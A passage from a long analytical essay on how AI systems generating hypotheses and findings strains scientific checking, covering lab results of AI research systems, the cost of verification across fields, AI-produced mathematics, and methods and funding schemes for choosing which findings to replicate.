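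Using several AI models may help less than it seems. Evans found that the 19 models without extended reasoning proposed very similar ideas, and found no sign that models from the same company were more alike than models from different companies. Reasoning models proposed more varied ideas. Similar ideas are more likely to contain the same errors, though they need not. Human scientists share errors too, since a whole field may learn from the same textbook or use the same faulty assay. The difference may only be that AI's errors spread to more findings at once, because so many people use the same few models.

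### Better guesses, or just more of them

People who expect AI to lower the base rate of true hypotheses can cite Ioannidis's argument that findings become less reliable as a field tests more relationships and selects them less carefully. When a hypothesis takes almost no effort to generate, researchers have less reason to discard a weak one. Google DeepMind is more hopeful, arguing that AI agents can read more of the literature than any person and help scientists decide which ideas to pursue.

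Suppose a field tests 100 human hypotheses, of which 10 percent are true, and then adds 900 from AI. If 1 percent of the AI hypotheses are true, the PPV across the whole field falls from 64 to 24 percent. If 20 percent are true, it rises to 79 percent. With the 1 percent rate, the field still makes more real discoveries, about 15 instead of 8, but it also reports about 49 false ones instead of 4 or 5. The human findings are as reliable as before, but readers who don't know which hypotheses came from humans will have to treat every finding with more suspicion.

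The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often AI hypotheses are true and how much that depends on people filtering them first.

### What laboratory tests have found

In the liver project, two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of Gary Peltz's did, but the comparison is too small to rule out luck. Two successes in three are compatible with a true success rate between about 9 and 99 percent. The AI looks better if drugs are counted instead of targets, since four of the five drugs used against its targets reduced scarring, but three of those four block the same protein. Both sides also had earlier evidence. Guan and colleagues note that vorinostat had already shown some promise in liver cells and rodents, while Peltz chose one of his targets because blocking it had reduced scarring in two mouse models.

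Co-Scientist's leukaemia results suggest that its success rate may be lower for newer ideas. Three of the five drugs that experts picked from its top 30 worked. When the developers asked for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against the disease, one of three worked. That drug, KIRA6, was very potent against one line of leukaemia cells, but two other lines were less sensitive to it than the non-cancerous control cells were. The drop could be due to chance, though it fits Google DeepMind's warning that agents tuned for originality are more likely to go wrong.

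Across the liver targets and the single leukaemia drugs, 6 of 11 candidates succeeded. Even allowing for the small sample, the true rate is probably above 20 percent, higher than the rough human baseline of 6 to 15 percent. But experts had chosen all 11, and slowing the growth of cells in a dish is an easy test for a cancer drug to pass. The result is therefore weak evidence about the thousands of candidates that a system like this could produce without an expert to sort them.

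Robin, a system from the AI research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses the results of its experiments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe how it searched for drugs to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away debris, then ranked 30 candidate drugs. The team tested the top five, and a compound called Y-27632 worked. In a second round of ten drugs, the best was ripasudil, a glaucoma treatment that acts on the same family of enzymes.

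This is hard to turn into a success rate. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, say that the first round tested ten drugs, not five. Y-27632 was also a fairly safe guess, because one of the papers Robin found had already shown that it could have this effect in the same type of cell. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, but a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. A drug developer might treat those two results very differently. Robin can repeat an analysis ten times and look for a consensus, which reduces random variation but would not expose a mistake that all ten runs share.

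Kosmos, a later system from some of the same developers, searches the literature and analyses existing datasets for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of its reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. The scientists judged 79.4 percent accurate:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
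| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations combining the two | 57.9% |

These figures measure something closer to reproduction than replication, because the scientists ran no new experiments. The interpretations, which are the part of a report most likely to contain a new idea, did worst. But judging from the percentages, there were only 19 interpretations and 11 passed, so the true pass rate could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths.

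The numbers are larger in protein design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two outside firms made and tested proteins that Claude models had designed to bind to 15 targets, and found working binders for 14. According to The Next Web, 22 to 35 percent of the individual designs worked, depending on the set-up, while Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10 to 15 percent. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that Claude often beat the results of earlier design competitions on the same targets. This is good evidence that AI can raise the base rate on a well-defined task with plenty of past data, though a comparison with past competitions is weaker than one where both sides work at the same time with the same tools.

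Another Anthropic project had a lower success rate. Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours, and 17 of the 211 tested in the laboratory (8 percent) met the binding criterion, according to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Those 211 had been selected for testing, so the rest would probably have done worse on average.

### How reporting inflates success rates

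Developers can make the same results look better or worse by choosing what to count. Claude succeeded on 93 percent of its targets, but at most 35 percent of its designs succeeded, because a target counts as a success if any one design binds to it. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) likewise reports at least one success for half of its 52 targets, after testing up to 20 designs for each. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* reports hit rates of "up to" 63.5 percent, which is the best case, not the average.

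Choosing which projects to publish can distort the record much more. Suppose 20 laboratories each test three AI hypotheses, and each hypothesis has a 20 percent chance of success. About two of the laboratories will have at least two successes. If only those two publish, readers will see a success rate of 67 percent or more. Nearly all the laboratory results above come from the AI systems' developers, who have an obvious reason to publicise the projects that went well. Zitnik says the evidence that AI systems can carry a biomedical idea through testing and revision is still often anecdotal.

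In a fairer test, the laboratory would receive hypotheses from people and AI systems without knowing which came from which, and would commit in advance to publishing every result. It would have to test about 200 hypotheses from each source to distinguish a success rate of 20 percent from one of 10 percent with the usual 80 percent power.

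## How the cost of checking differs between fields

Testing 400 hypotheses to compare people with AI systems would be manageable for a firm that screens protein designs, but almost impossible if the hypotheses were about medical treatments. In 2018 Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated that the trials supporting new US drug approvals in 2015 and 2016 had a median cost of $19 million. At that price, 400 trials would cost $7.6 billion.

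Fields also differ in how long a check takes, how much it settles and whether a machine can do it. The figures in this comparison come from real projects, and the other entries are rough judgements:

| Kind of research | Cost of a decisive check | Time | How much it settles | Can a machine do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A little computing, once the proof is in a formal language | Minutes to hours | Almost everything, if the formal statement is right | Yes, except for judging the statement |
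| Algorithm search | Computing only | Seconds to days | Everything, if the score is the real goal | Yes |
| Materials and chemistry | Low for a routine scan, high for a second technique | 8 minutes for an A-Lab scan, months for hard cases | Often only part of the question | Partly |
| Laboratory biology | Staff, cells or animals, and reagents | 25 days for one batch of liver organoids | A moderate amount, after several batches | Only for simple tests |
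| Medicine | $19 million for a typical trial behind a new drug | Years | A lot, for similar patients and doses | No |
| Social science | About $41,000 per paper in SCORE | Months to years | A moderate amount | Only the analysis |
| Public datasets | Little if unused data exist, otherwise a new survey | Hours or years | Little about causes | Only the analysis |
| One-off events | Depends on what evidence survives | Years to decades | Varies widely | Rarely |

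A check can take a lot of work and still be worthwhile if it gives a clear answer. You et al. point out that experts may need months to check a major proof, but their verdict usually settles whether it is correct. A noisy experiment may take just as long and leave people still disagreeing about the result.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. It applies the same checks throughout a long proof, whereas a human reviewer may tire and read the later pages less closely.

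This check applies to the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, so people still have to confirm that the formal version means what mathematicians intended. Mistakes are easy to make. For example, Lean's main library treats any number divided by zero as zero, so if the writer forgets to exclude zero, the statement may be true for a reason unrelated to the original problem.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Confirming this takes far less work than checking the proofs by hand. One paper, on a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced, is 199 pages long, but its formal statement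 is nine lines and uses the Lean library's standard definition of the function.

The other results need human readers, at least until someone formalises them. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). In less than a day, it withdrew three papers because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Some results also depend on others in the same release. One paper shows that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results, so anyone checking it has to check all three.

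OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000 per result. The 372 results would then have cost between $37,000 and $372,000 in total, about as much as one to nine SCORE replications.

The model attempted about 4,000 problems and solved around 9 percent of them, some only in part. Such a low success rate is tolerable when proofs are easy to check, because an attempt that yields no valid proof wastes only a few hours of computing. If an AI system instead made 4,000 claims about human behaviour and 9 percent were true, finding the true ones would take 4,000 studies, which would cost $164 million at SCORE's average cost per study.

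### Correct proofs that nobody understands

One of the formalised results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding a slightly better approximation than standard methods give is as hard as finding the exact answer. The day after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people seemed to understand almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has spent much of her career on the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask a model to assemble one key claim from pieces scattered through the text.

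Thang Luong of Google DeepMind had predicted this kind of "proof indigestion" in July, with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. If a specialist needed two months to understand each of the 372 results, understanding them all would take 62 years of work, and few people have the background to understand any given result.

A mathematician who only wants to use a theorem can rely on its Lean proof without following it, but extending the method or finding a simpler argument requires understanding the proof. AGMAI, a group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study that advises AI companies, wants those companies to pay for the work of understanding proofs but not to direct it. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians, also asks companies to formalise proofs as far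 as possible, publish the prompts for every result and disclose how many similar problems their models failed to solve. OpenAI says it drew on this advice and will fund workshops and conferences. It released the number of problems attempted but published prompts for only ten results.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that mathematicians should give less credit for the first proof of a result, especially when AI can supply one with little effort, and should reward people who turn a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. It also holds that authors remain responsible for their claims even when a formal proof or an AI check supports them.

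Conferences have had to act sooner. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. It expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new limits, and in November it listed 1,665. If three of the programme committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would have to read about 50 on average. STOC says in explaining its new rules that AI has made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them, and that authors who do so would probably give poor talks.

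The STOC rules for 2027 limit each author to five papers. The papers are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, with some conditions. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

A recorded talk is a weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse a script and nobody can interrupt with a question. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that some theory faculty want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards and to test the candidate's grasp of them, for example with a talk at a blackboard. That would be a better test, but it would take time from the specialists who are needed to read the proofs.

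### Automatic scoring, and its limits

When AI searches for algorithms, a computer can often score each candidate as soon as it appears. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve starts with a problem written as code and a way to score solutions. It generates many candidate programs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, varies them and repeats, all without supervision. It has helped design Google's chips and helped the mathematician Terence Tao solve several open problems.

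Zitnik notes that generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates has improved results on mathematical problems open for decades. In biomedicine, the feedback is sparse, late and noisy. A program might score thousands of candidates in an hour, but a system that learned from liver organoid experiments, which take 25 days each, would get about 14 rounds of feedback a year. Running more organoids in parallel would give it more data in each round but wouldn't make the rounds more frequent.

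An automatic score can confirm a result only if it measures the real goal. When the goal is to fit as many points as possible into a grid without breaking some rule, a computer can check any arrangement exactly. In the search for a better catalyst, however, the score comes from a simulation, and Google DeepMind describes the highest-scoring candidates as leads that chemists still have to make and measure.

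Luong hopes that tools from mathematics will help other sciences with their shortage of checks. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why Lean can't simply be extended to those sciences. The natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms to reason from (quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity contradict each other), and translating an informal claim into a formal one can introduce errors.

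Among the experimental sciences, physics comes closest to letting researchers check findings by reasoning alone, because its theories are mathematical. A system called AI-Descartes looks for formulas that fit a set of measurements, then uses logical reasoning to estimate how far each one departs from what accepted theory implies. This can expose a formula that fits the data by luck. But a formula that contradicts the theory might be a mistake or a discovery, and only new measurements could show which.

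### Materials, cells and patients

Chemists can often make a material faster than they can identify it. The A-Lab's quick X-ray scans were not enough to reliably distinguish some new crystals from familiar ones. Neutron beams can help with difficult cases, but few facilities produce them, and chemists usually have to apply months ahead. Claims about performance take even longer to check. Testing a battery material over 1,000 charging cycles of two hours each takes 83 days.

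Researchers can announce results well before such tests. Cornelio and colleagues observe that in materials science and drug research, "discovery" often means identifying a promising candidate. A paper can therefore report thousands of candidates as discoveries even though nobody has made or measured them.

Laboratory biology is harder to automate. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are still mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Biological tests also need many samples. The invented scarring drug needed about 64 organoids per group, and detecting an effect half as large would take about 250. You et al. argue that true improvements tend to shrink as a field matures. If so, each check will cost more even if the price of an organoid stays the same.

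The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology shows how slow this work can be. It took about eight years to complete 50 experiments.

Clinical trials are slower and more expensive, but a large, well-run trial can settle whether a drug helps patients like those enrolled. Researchers can't run a trial that deliberately exposes people to something they suspect is harmful, so in those cases they have to rely on observational studies, which compare people who happened to be exposed with people who weren't.

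Medicine also has a barrier that most fields lack, because a company generally can't sell a new drug until trials have satisfied a regulator. Unchecked claims about drugs should therefore accumulate mainly in papers about cells and mice. The barrier is weaker for drugs already on the market. Doctors in the United States may prescribe an approved drug for a different disease without a new trial, so they could legally give vorinostat to a patient with liver scarring based on the organoid results. AI systems that search for new uses of old drugs produce claims of this kind.

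### New samples and old datasets

Some checks in social science are cheap. If participants in a short online experiment cost $3 each, the 1,050 people needed to test for a correlation of 0.10 would cost about $3,150. Most of the remaining cost is the time researchers spend designing the study and analysing the answers. Studies of schools or elections are harder to repeat, because the team may have to wait for a new school year or another vote, and conditions may have changed by then.

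Findings from public datasets cost far less to produce. NHANES, a US government survey, combines interviews, medical examinations and blood tests for about 5,000 people a year, and anyone can download the results. In an afternoon, a researcher can test whether one factor, such as a vitamin, is linked to one illness, such as depression. With 100 factors and 50 illnesses, there are 5,000 pairs to test, and about 250 of them would cross the usual threshold for statistical significance even if no factor were related to any illness.

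In a 2025 *PLOS Biology* study, Tulsi Suchak and colleagues identified 341 papers that followed this formula. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Many authors had used only some of the available survey years without a clear reason, which suggests that they may have chosen the years that gave a positive result. When Suchak's team corrected the results of a group of papers about depression for the number of comparisons, fewer than half of the reported links remained significant.

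The researchers suspect that AI and paper mills are responsible for much of this growth, but they can't show who or what wrote any given paper. The rise was already under way in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so AI can't easily explain the start of the surge, though it may well have helped speed it up. Some of the same researchers have since reported unusually fast growth in papers based on other open health data, so the problem is not limited to one survey.

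Some of these findings would be easy to test. If a paper used three of eight survey cycles, anyone could repeat the analysis on the other five, which cover different people. An AI agent could do this for hundreds of papers. A link that did not appear in the unused cycles would probably have been due to chance or selection.

A link that held up in other survey years would still be little evidence of a cause. People who eat more fruit may also smoke less and earn more, and the same pattern would appear in every survey year. For some questions no unused data exist, because the survey measured the relevant chemical in only one or two cycles. Researchers can then produce in an afternoon a finding that would take a new survey or a trial to check.

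### Events that happen only once

Researchers can't rerun an extinction or a war, but they can check an explanation of one by looking for other traces it predicts. In 1980 a team led by Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs. Their evidence was that rocks from that time contained unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare on Earth's surface but more common in asteroids. If they were right, there should have been a huge crater of the same age. In 1991 geologists identified one at Chicxulub in Mexico.

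The search for the crater took 11 years, and it could have failed even if the theory was true, because erosion or the movement of the sea floor could have destroyed it. Sometimes the surviving evidence supports two incompatible answers, as in the dispute over the age of the Monte Verde camp. More AI-generated explanations would not help much there, because archaeologists need better evidence from the site.

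Checking is often easier in astronomy, because most stars can be observed again. Cornelio and colleagues describe how Walter Sydney Adams reported in 1924 that light from a star had shifted as Einstein's theory of gravity predicted. His measurements were flawed, and later work took decades to correct them. A brief event such as a collision between two stars cannot be observed again, so astronomers depend on several instruments having recorded it independently.

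### Where unchecked results should accumulate

Unchecked results should build up fastest where AI makes claims cheap to produce, checks are expensive or settle little, and authors can publish without one. Formulaic health papers meet all of these conditions. A new proof is also cheap to produce, and its authors can publish without a formal check, but the check itself is cheap and decisive. A few counts allow a rough test of the prediction:

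| Body of AI-generated claims | Number | Checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's results on open mathematical problems | 372 | About 156, by Lean | 42% |
| Possible software flaws from Project Glasswing | 37,966 | 6,376, by outside security firms | 17% |
| GNoME's most promising crystals | About 380,000 | 736, which other laboratories had made | 0.2% |
| Protein designs from one Anthropic project | 318,000 | 211, by laboratory tests | 0.07% |

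As predicted, a computer checked the largest share of claims, people examining software checked the next largest, and laboratories checked almost none. The comparison is loose, because the protein designers never meant to test every design, the GNoME count is three years old, and the shares also depend on how many claims each system produced. If OpenAI had released 300,000 proofs, the available people and computers might have formalised only a small fraction of them.

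Mathematics could develop a growing backlog like the one in software if the work of confirming statements and understanding proofs falls behind.

Counts of new papers are less useful for testing the prediction, because they have risen sharply in fields with very different checks. Machine learning experiments run on computers and are often cheap to repeat, yet submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 in one year, according to STOC's figures. ICLR now limits authors to 20 papers each, or one if they have never published at a major AI conference. The number of submissions seems to depend more directly on the effort needed to write a paper than on the cost of checking it, which affects how many papers remain untested.

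A rival prediction is that AI effort will move to fields where results are easy to check, leaving slower fields with fewer AI-generated claims than the first prediction implies. Hall's reporting supports this. AI companies have turned to mathematical proofs to show what their models can do, while drug discovery and experimental biology have not accelerated nearly as much. Easy checks also help developers train better models. According to Cornelio and colleagues, Google DeepMind translated a million mathematical problems into Lean and trained its AlphaProof system on them. Biologists have no comparable way to check answers about liver disease on that scale.

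Both predictions could hold, because they concern people with different aims. An AI company that wants to demonstrate a breakthrough needs a result that others can confirm, which favours mathematics. A paper mill, or an author who needs a publication, does better in fields where reviewers can't easily show that a claim is wrong. Effort may also shift within a field. A laboratory with robots that photograph cells has good reason to ask its AI system for hypotheses it can test with photographs, and to neglect those that require experiments on ageing mice.

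The best available comparison of ordinary authors favours the first prediction. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who write with AI produced more, and that the increase was larger in biology and the social sciences, where checks are generally slower and less decisive, than in physics, mathematics and computer science. But these figures predate the autumn's proofs, and the gap between fields may depend more on how much of an author's time goes into writing.

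## Choosing which findings to replicate first

At SCORE's average cost of $41,000 a paper, a funder with $1 million could replicate only about 24 of the roughly 3,000 suitable papers that SCORE's journals published each year.

The psychologist Rolf Zwaan and colleagues argued in 2017 that researchers should choose replications as they choose original studies, by following their interests and expertise. Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding What to Replicate*, doubt that this would make the best use of scarce resources. They also point out that researchers may avoid replications if they can't tell which ones a journal would value. Some replications are clearly worth less than others. Hundreds of psychology classes replicate the Stroop effect every year (people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour), so another 20 replications would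 teach us little.

### Replication value and its formula

Isager and colleagues define the *replication value* of a claim as the most that anyone could expect to gain by replicating it. It depends on how much it matters to be right about the claim, and on how uncertain the claim is now. If uncertainty means the probability of being wrong, then

replication value = value × uncertainty

The Stroop effect scores low because almost nobody doubts it. A doubtful claim also scores low if no decision depends on it.

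Neither quantity is easy to measure, so Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, propose stand-ins that anyone can look up:

RV = C/(Y + 1) × 1/√n

C is the number of times other papers have cited the study, Y is its age in years, and n is its number of participants. Adding 1 to Y avoids dividing by zero when a paper is less than a year old. The formula uses the square root of n because a study needs four times as many participants to halve its margin of error. The full version also lets users adjust C, for example because citation rates differ between fields.

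Here is the calculation for two invented studies:

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 40 | 180 |
| Age in years | 4 | 5 |
| Participants | 36 | 900 |
| C/(Y + 1) | 8 | 30 |
| 1/√n | 1/6 | 1/30 |
| RV | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Study 1 comes first because it had so few participants, even though other papers cite it much less often. If a team repeated it with 325 new people, n would rise from 36 to 361 and the score would fall to 0.42, whether the new result agreed with the old one or contradicted it.

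The formula is only meant to shorten a long list. A team would gather the studies it can repeat, calculate a score for each, examine the highest scorers closely, and then choose which to replicate.

To test the formula, Isager and colleagues compared 167 replicated psychology studies with 4,071 others, most of which had probably not been replicated. The median score was 1.01 for the replicated studies and 0.22 for the rest. This suggests that the formula roughly matches how researchers already choose studies to replicate, but it doesn't show that they choose well. The citation counts also date from 2020, after the replications, and a well-known replication can increase citations of the original study.

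### The dispute over citations and sample size

In *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact*, René Bekkers (2025) of VU Amsterdam rejects using citation counts and sample size to choose which findings to replicate first. A policy can affect millions of people even if scientists rarely cite the study behind it. Most people would want to check a study that supported a reading programme in thousands of schools before a study of how people rate cartoons. Bekkers would replace sample size with the severity of the original test, meaning how likely it was to expose a false claim. A preregistered study of 100 people may be a more severe test than a study of 900 in which researchers tried several analyses and reported the best one.

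Bekkers also cites evidence that findings which fail to replicate are cited more than those that succeed, so replicators who used the formula would tend to choose findings that fail. This objection is weaker if the aim is to find false claims that people rely on, but stronger when everyone already expects the failure, because then the replication changes few minds.

He also proposes favouring studies with clearly reported methods and available data. This would save replicators a lot of trouble, but it would also spare authors who describe their work badly from scrutiny. Applied strictly, it would have ruled out every paper in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology.

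Pittelkow, Field and van Ravenzwaaij (2025), in *Thinking beyond RVCN*, object that the formula leaves out feasibility, which replicators consider very important. They also compared its scores with their own earlier recommendations, which they had based on the strength of the statistical evidence and a close reading of each paper. In one set of 57 results, the 8 they recommended had a median score of 0.42, while the others had a median of 0.88. In another set, the medians were equal. The formula could therefore remove good candidates before anyone reads them. But 8 results is a small sample, and nobody knows which method picks the more useful replications.

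In *The value of replications goes beyond replicability*, Feldman (2025) worries more about the misuse of replication value. His team at the University of Hong Kong has completed over 120 replications, and he says journal reviewers have already used the concept to judge the team's finished work. By one estimate, only about 0.2 percent of psychology papers are direct replications, so he thinks almost any first replication is worth publishing. He also argues that citation counts reflect old inequalities of power in academia, and that replications can revive good work that others ignored.

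In the paper that introduced the formula, Isager and colleagues already acknowledge that citations are a poor guide to clinical or social impact and that sample size doesn't reflect flaws in a study's design. They don't recommend using the formula until researchers have tested it further. Their main defence is that better measures take more work, while a rough score is useful if it picks better studies than random selection would. They deal with feasibility outside the formula. Before calculating any scores, a team removes the studies it can't repeat. That answers part of the criticism from Pittelkow and colleagues, but not the worry that good candidates with low scores would never get a close reading.

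### A new finding with no citations

The formula is of little use for a finding that an AI system reported last week. The finding has no citations yet, so C is zero and the score is zero, regardless of how many organoids the study used. A field that received 3,200 new findings in a year, as in year five of the earlier backlog example, would start with all of them tied at zero.

The first citation then has far too much influence. A new study of 20 people with one citation scores 0.22, the same as the median study in the psychology comparison group. For young papers, Isager and colleagues suggest using the exact age in days instead of adding 1. A single citation on day ten would then count as 36.5 citations a year and raise the score to about 8. An AI-written paper could supply that citation for a few dollars.

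Sample size can also mislead. Findings from a big public health survey get a low score because the sample is large, even when an agent found them by testing thousands of pairs of factors and illnesses.

Isager and colleagues recommend more sophisticated citation forecasts where possible, but these need data that a week-old paper doesn't have. For a new finding, it makes more sense to ask people directly how they plan to use it.

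### Weighing the loss against the cost

One way to do this is to estimate the probability that a finding is false and multiply it by the loss that a replication would prevent if so. This is still value times uncertainty, but in dollars, so a funder can compare it with the cost of the replication. Consider three invented findings:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is false | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
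| Loss if it is false and people rely on it | $1,000,000 | $20,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss avoided | $500,000 | $2,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of replication | $200,000 | $2,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Return per dollar spent | $2.50 | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Net gain | $300,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

The order is C, A, B by return per dollar and A, C, B by net gain. Replicating B would avoid the largest loss but would only break even.

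The best ranking depends on what is scarce. If only one team is free, it should replicate A, because A's net gain is ten times C's. If money is scarce and there are many findings like C, a funder could replicate 20 of them for $200,000 and avoid $800,000 in losses. Spending the same amount on A would avoid $500,000.

With only these three findings and exactly $200,000, ranking by return per dollar leads to the wrong choice. The funder would pay for C and have $190,000 left, which is not enough for A. Another $10,000 would pay for both. A funder choosing among a few large projects should therefore compare combinations that fit the budget.

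The results also depend heavily on the probabilities, which are hard to forecast. If the chance that B is false were 0.2 instead of 0.1, B's net gain would rise from zero to $2 million, the highest of the three, though its return per dollar would still be the lowest.

The table also assumes that a replication always gives the right answer and that people act on it. Suppose the replication of B has 80 percent power. There is an 18 percent chance that B is true and the replication misses the effect, and only about a 10 percent chance that B is false and the replication fails to support it. If the replication fails, B therefore still has a nearly two-thirds chance of being true, and abandoning it could be a large loss. B needs a larger replication, which would cost more than the table allows.

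If everyone already thinks C is probably false, they may not be relying on it, in which case replicating it would prevent little loss.

### Findings that others depend on

This way of counting favours findings that a lot of other work depends on. Suppose ten laboratories each plan a $300,000 project that would be worthless if a certain finding were false, and the finding has a 20 percent chance of being false. The expected waste is $600,000, so a $50,000 replication would return $12 for every dollar spent. Replicating the ten projects' results instead would cost ten times as much, and the laboratories would already have spent their money.

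A finding can also deserve priority because one expensive decision depends on it. If a company planned a $19 million trial of vorinostat based only on the organoid result, even a 5 percent chance that the result was false would justify spending up to $950,000 to find out. This again assumes that the replication would show whether the result was true and that the company would cancel the trial if the replication failed.

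Timing matters as much as the number of dependent projects. Isager and colleagues note that a replication can only improve decisions people haven't yet made. Once the ten laboratories have spent half their money, the expected saving falls to $300,000. Citations usually come after that spending, so a ranking based on them will often identify an important finding too late. AI makes the timing harder. If agents build on a result within a week, a replication that takes a year can't prevent that work, though it may still prevent the experiments and trials that follow.

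Funders would also need to know which findings depend on which. A citation is weak evidence of dependence, since an author may mention a paper in passing or base a whole project on it. In September 2026, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) launched Linked Discoveries, an experimental tool that shows the publications most closely related to a biomedical paper. It could help identify possible dependencies, but two papers can be closely related without either depending on the other. The linked diagrams of claims and evidence that Ma proposes would be more useful. AI systems could also record the papers behind each hypothesis, so that a funder could see when hundreds of hypotheses depended on the same unreplicated experiment.

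### What funders have tried

Ten years ago, the Dutch Research Council became the first national research funder to offer grants for replications, according to *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). Lakens (2016), one of the researchers who later proposed the formula, says he helped create the fund after he and Sander Koole published a paper on rewarding replication.

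The council set aside €3 million for the first three years. Researchers proposed studies they wanted to repeat, and other scientists reviewed the proposals. Isager and colleagues report that the council could fund only about 10 percent of the proposals each year, though reviewers had rated many of the others highly. If the rejected proposals cost about as much as the successful ones, funding every proposal would have taken around €30 million. Open calls like this favour feasible replications, because researchers propose studies they are willing and able to repeat, but they miss findings that nobody volunteers to check.

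Some of the grant holders later published their advice in *Replication studies in the Netherlands* (Derksen, Meirmans and colleagues, 2024). They argue that replicators often need to improve on the original study, even if that means departing from its methods. Such changes can make the new result more useful to people who rely on the claim, but they also make a failed replication harder to interpret, because they might have caused the failure. They also recommend trying replication in the humanities.

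An earlier NIH scheme in the United States offered $50,000 per study. Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* points out that applicants had to supply the protocols and any unique materials to the contractor doing the work. In practice, this limited the scheme to scientists who wanted their own studies replicated. Scientists who doubted their own findings would have had little reason to apply.

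In January 2026, NIH staff presented *R3PEATS*, a much larger programme that would spend $175 million over five years, including $100 million for centres that repeated high-impact biomedical studies. An advisory council asked for changes, partly because it feared that the centres would repeat only a small group of studies. The May revision, NIH's *R3PEATS* (2026), cut the centres' share to $74.4 million and added small grants so that more laboratories could take part. Under the revised plan, outside experts would have judged proposed replications by their feasibility and their potential for high or broad impact.

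The programme that NIH announced in September has a budget of $174 million but no replication centres. *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check anything* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that none of the money is set aside specifically for replicating published findings. Council members had worried that a small group would choose the targets, and that replications might "re-adjudicate established science" and discourage innovation. The article concludes that NIH asked its grantees whether it should check their work and they said no.

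The budget supports the magazine's main point, but the programme may still produce some relevant evidence. It includes $45 million for "multi-team triangulation", which usually means having several teams approach one question in different ways. NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025) calls this "reproducibility", an unusual use of the word. Some of these projects might test published claims, but NIH has not reserved the money for that.

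The council's concern about who chooses the findings to replicate is reasonable, since being selected can cast doubt on a scientist's work before the replication has produced a result. A funder could reduce this problem by publishing its selection rule in advance, along with the scores of the studies it did not select.

### Findings that never reach the top of the list

However findings are ranked, most go unchecked, and together these can matter more than the ones at the top. Suppose the funder with $1 million picks the 24 most important of the year's 3,000 papers, and each has an expected loss of $500,000, for a total of $12 million. If each of the other 2,976 papers has an expected loss of only $10,000, they account for nearly $30 million. Replicating any one of them would cost $41,000, more than its expected loss, so the funder is right to skip each one, but more than two thirds of the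 total expected loss remains.

Cheaper checks would help with some of these papers. If an AI agent could rerun an analysis for $100, the rerun would be worthwhile even with only a 2 percent chance of preventing a $10,000 loss. But it would not catch errors in the original data.

Priority lists also can't show how reliable a field is overall, because the findings at the top are unusual by design. Random selection would avoid that problem and give obscure findings some chance of being replicated.

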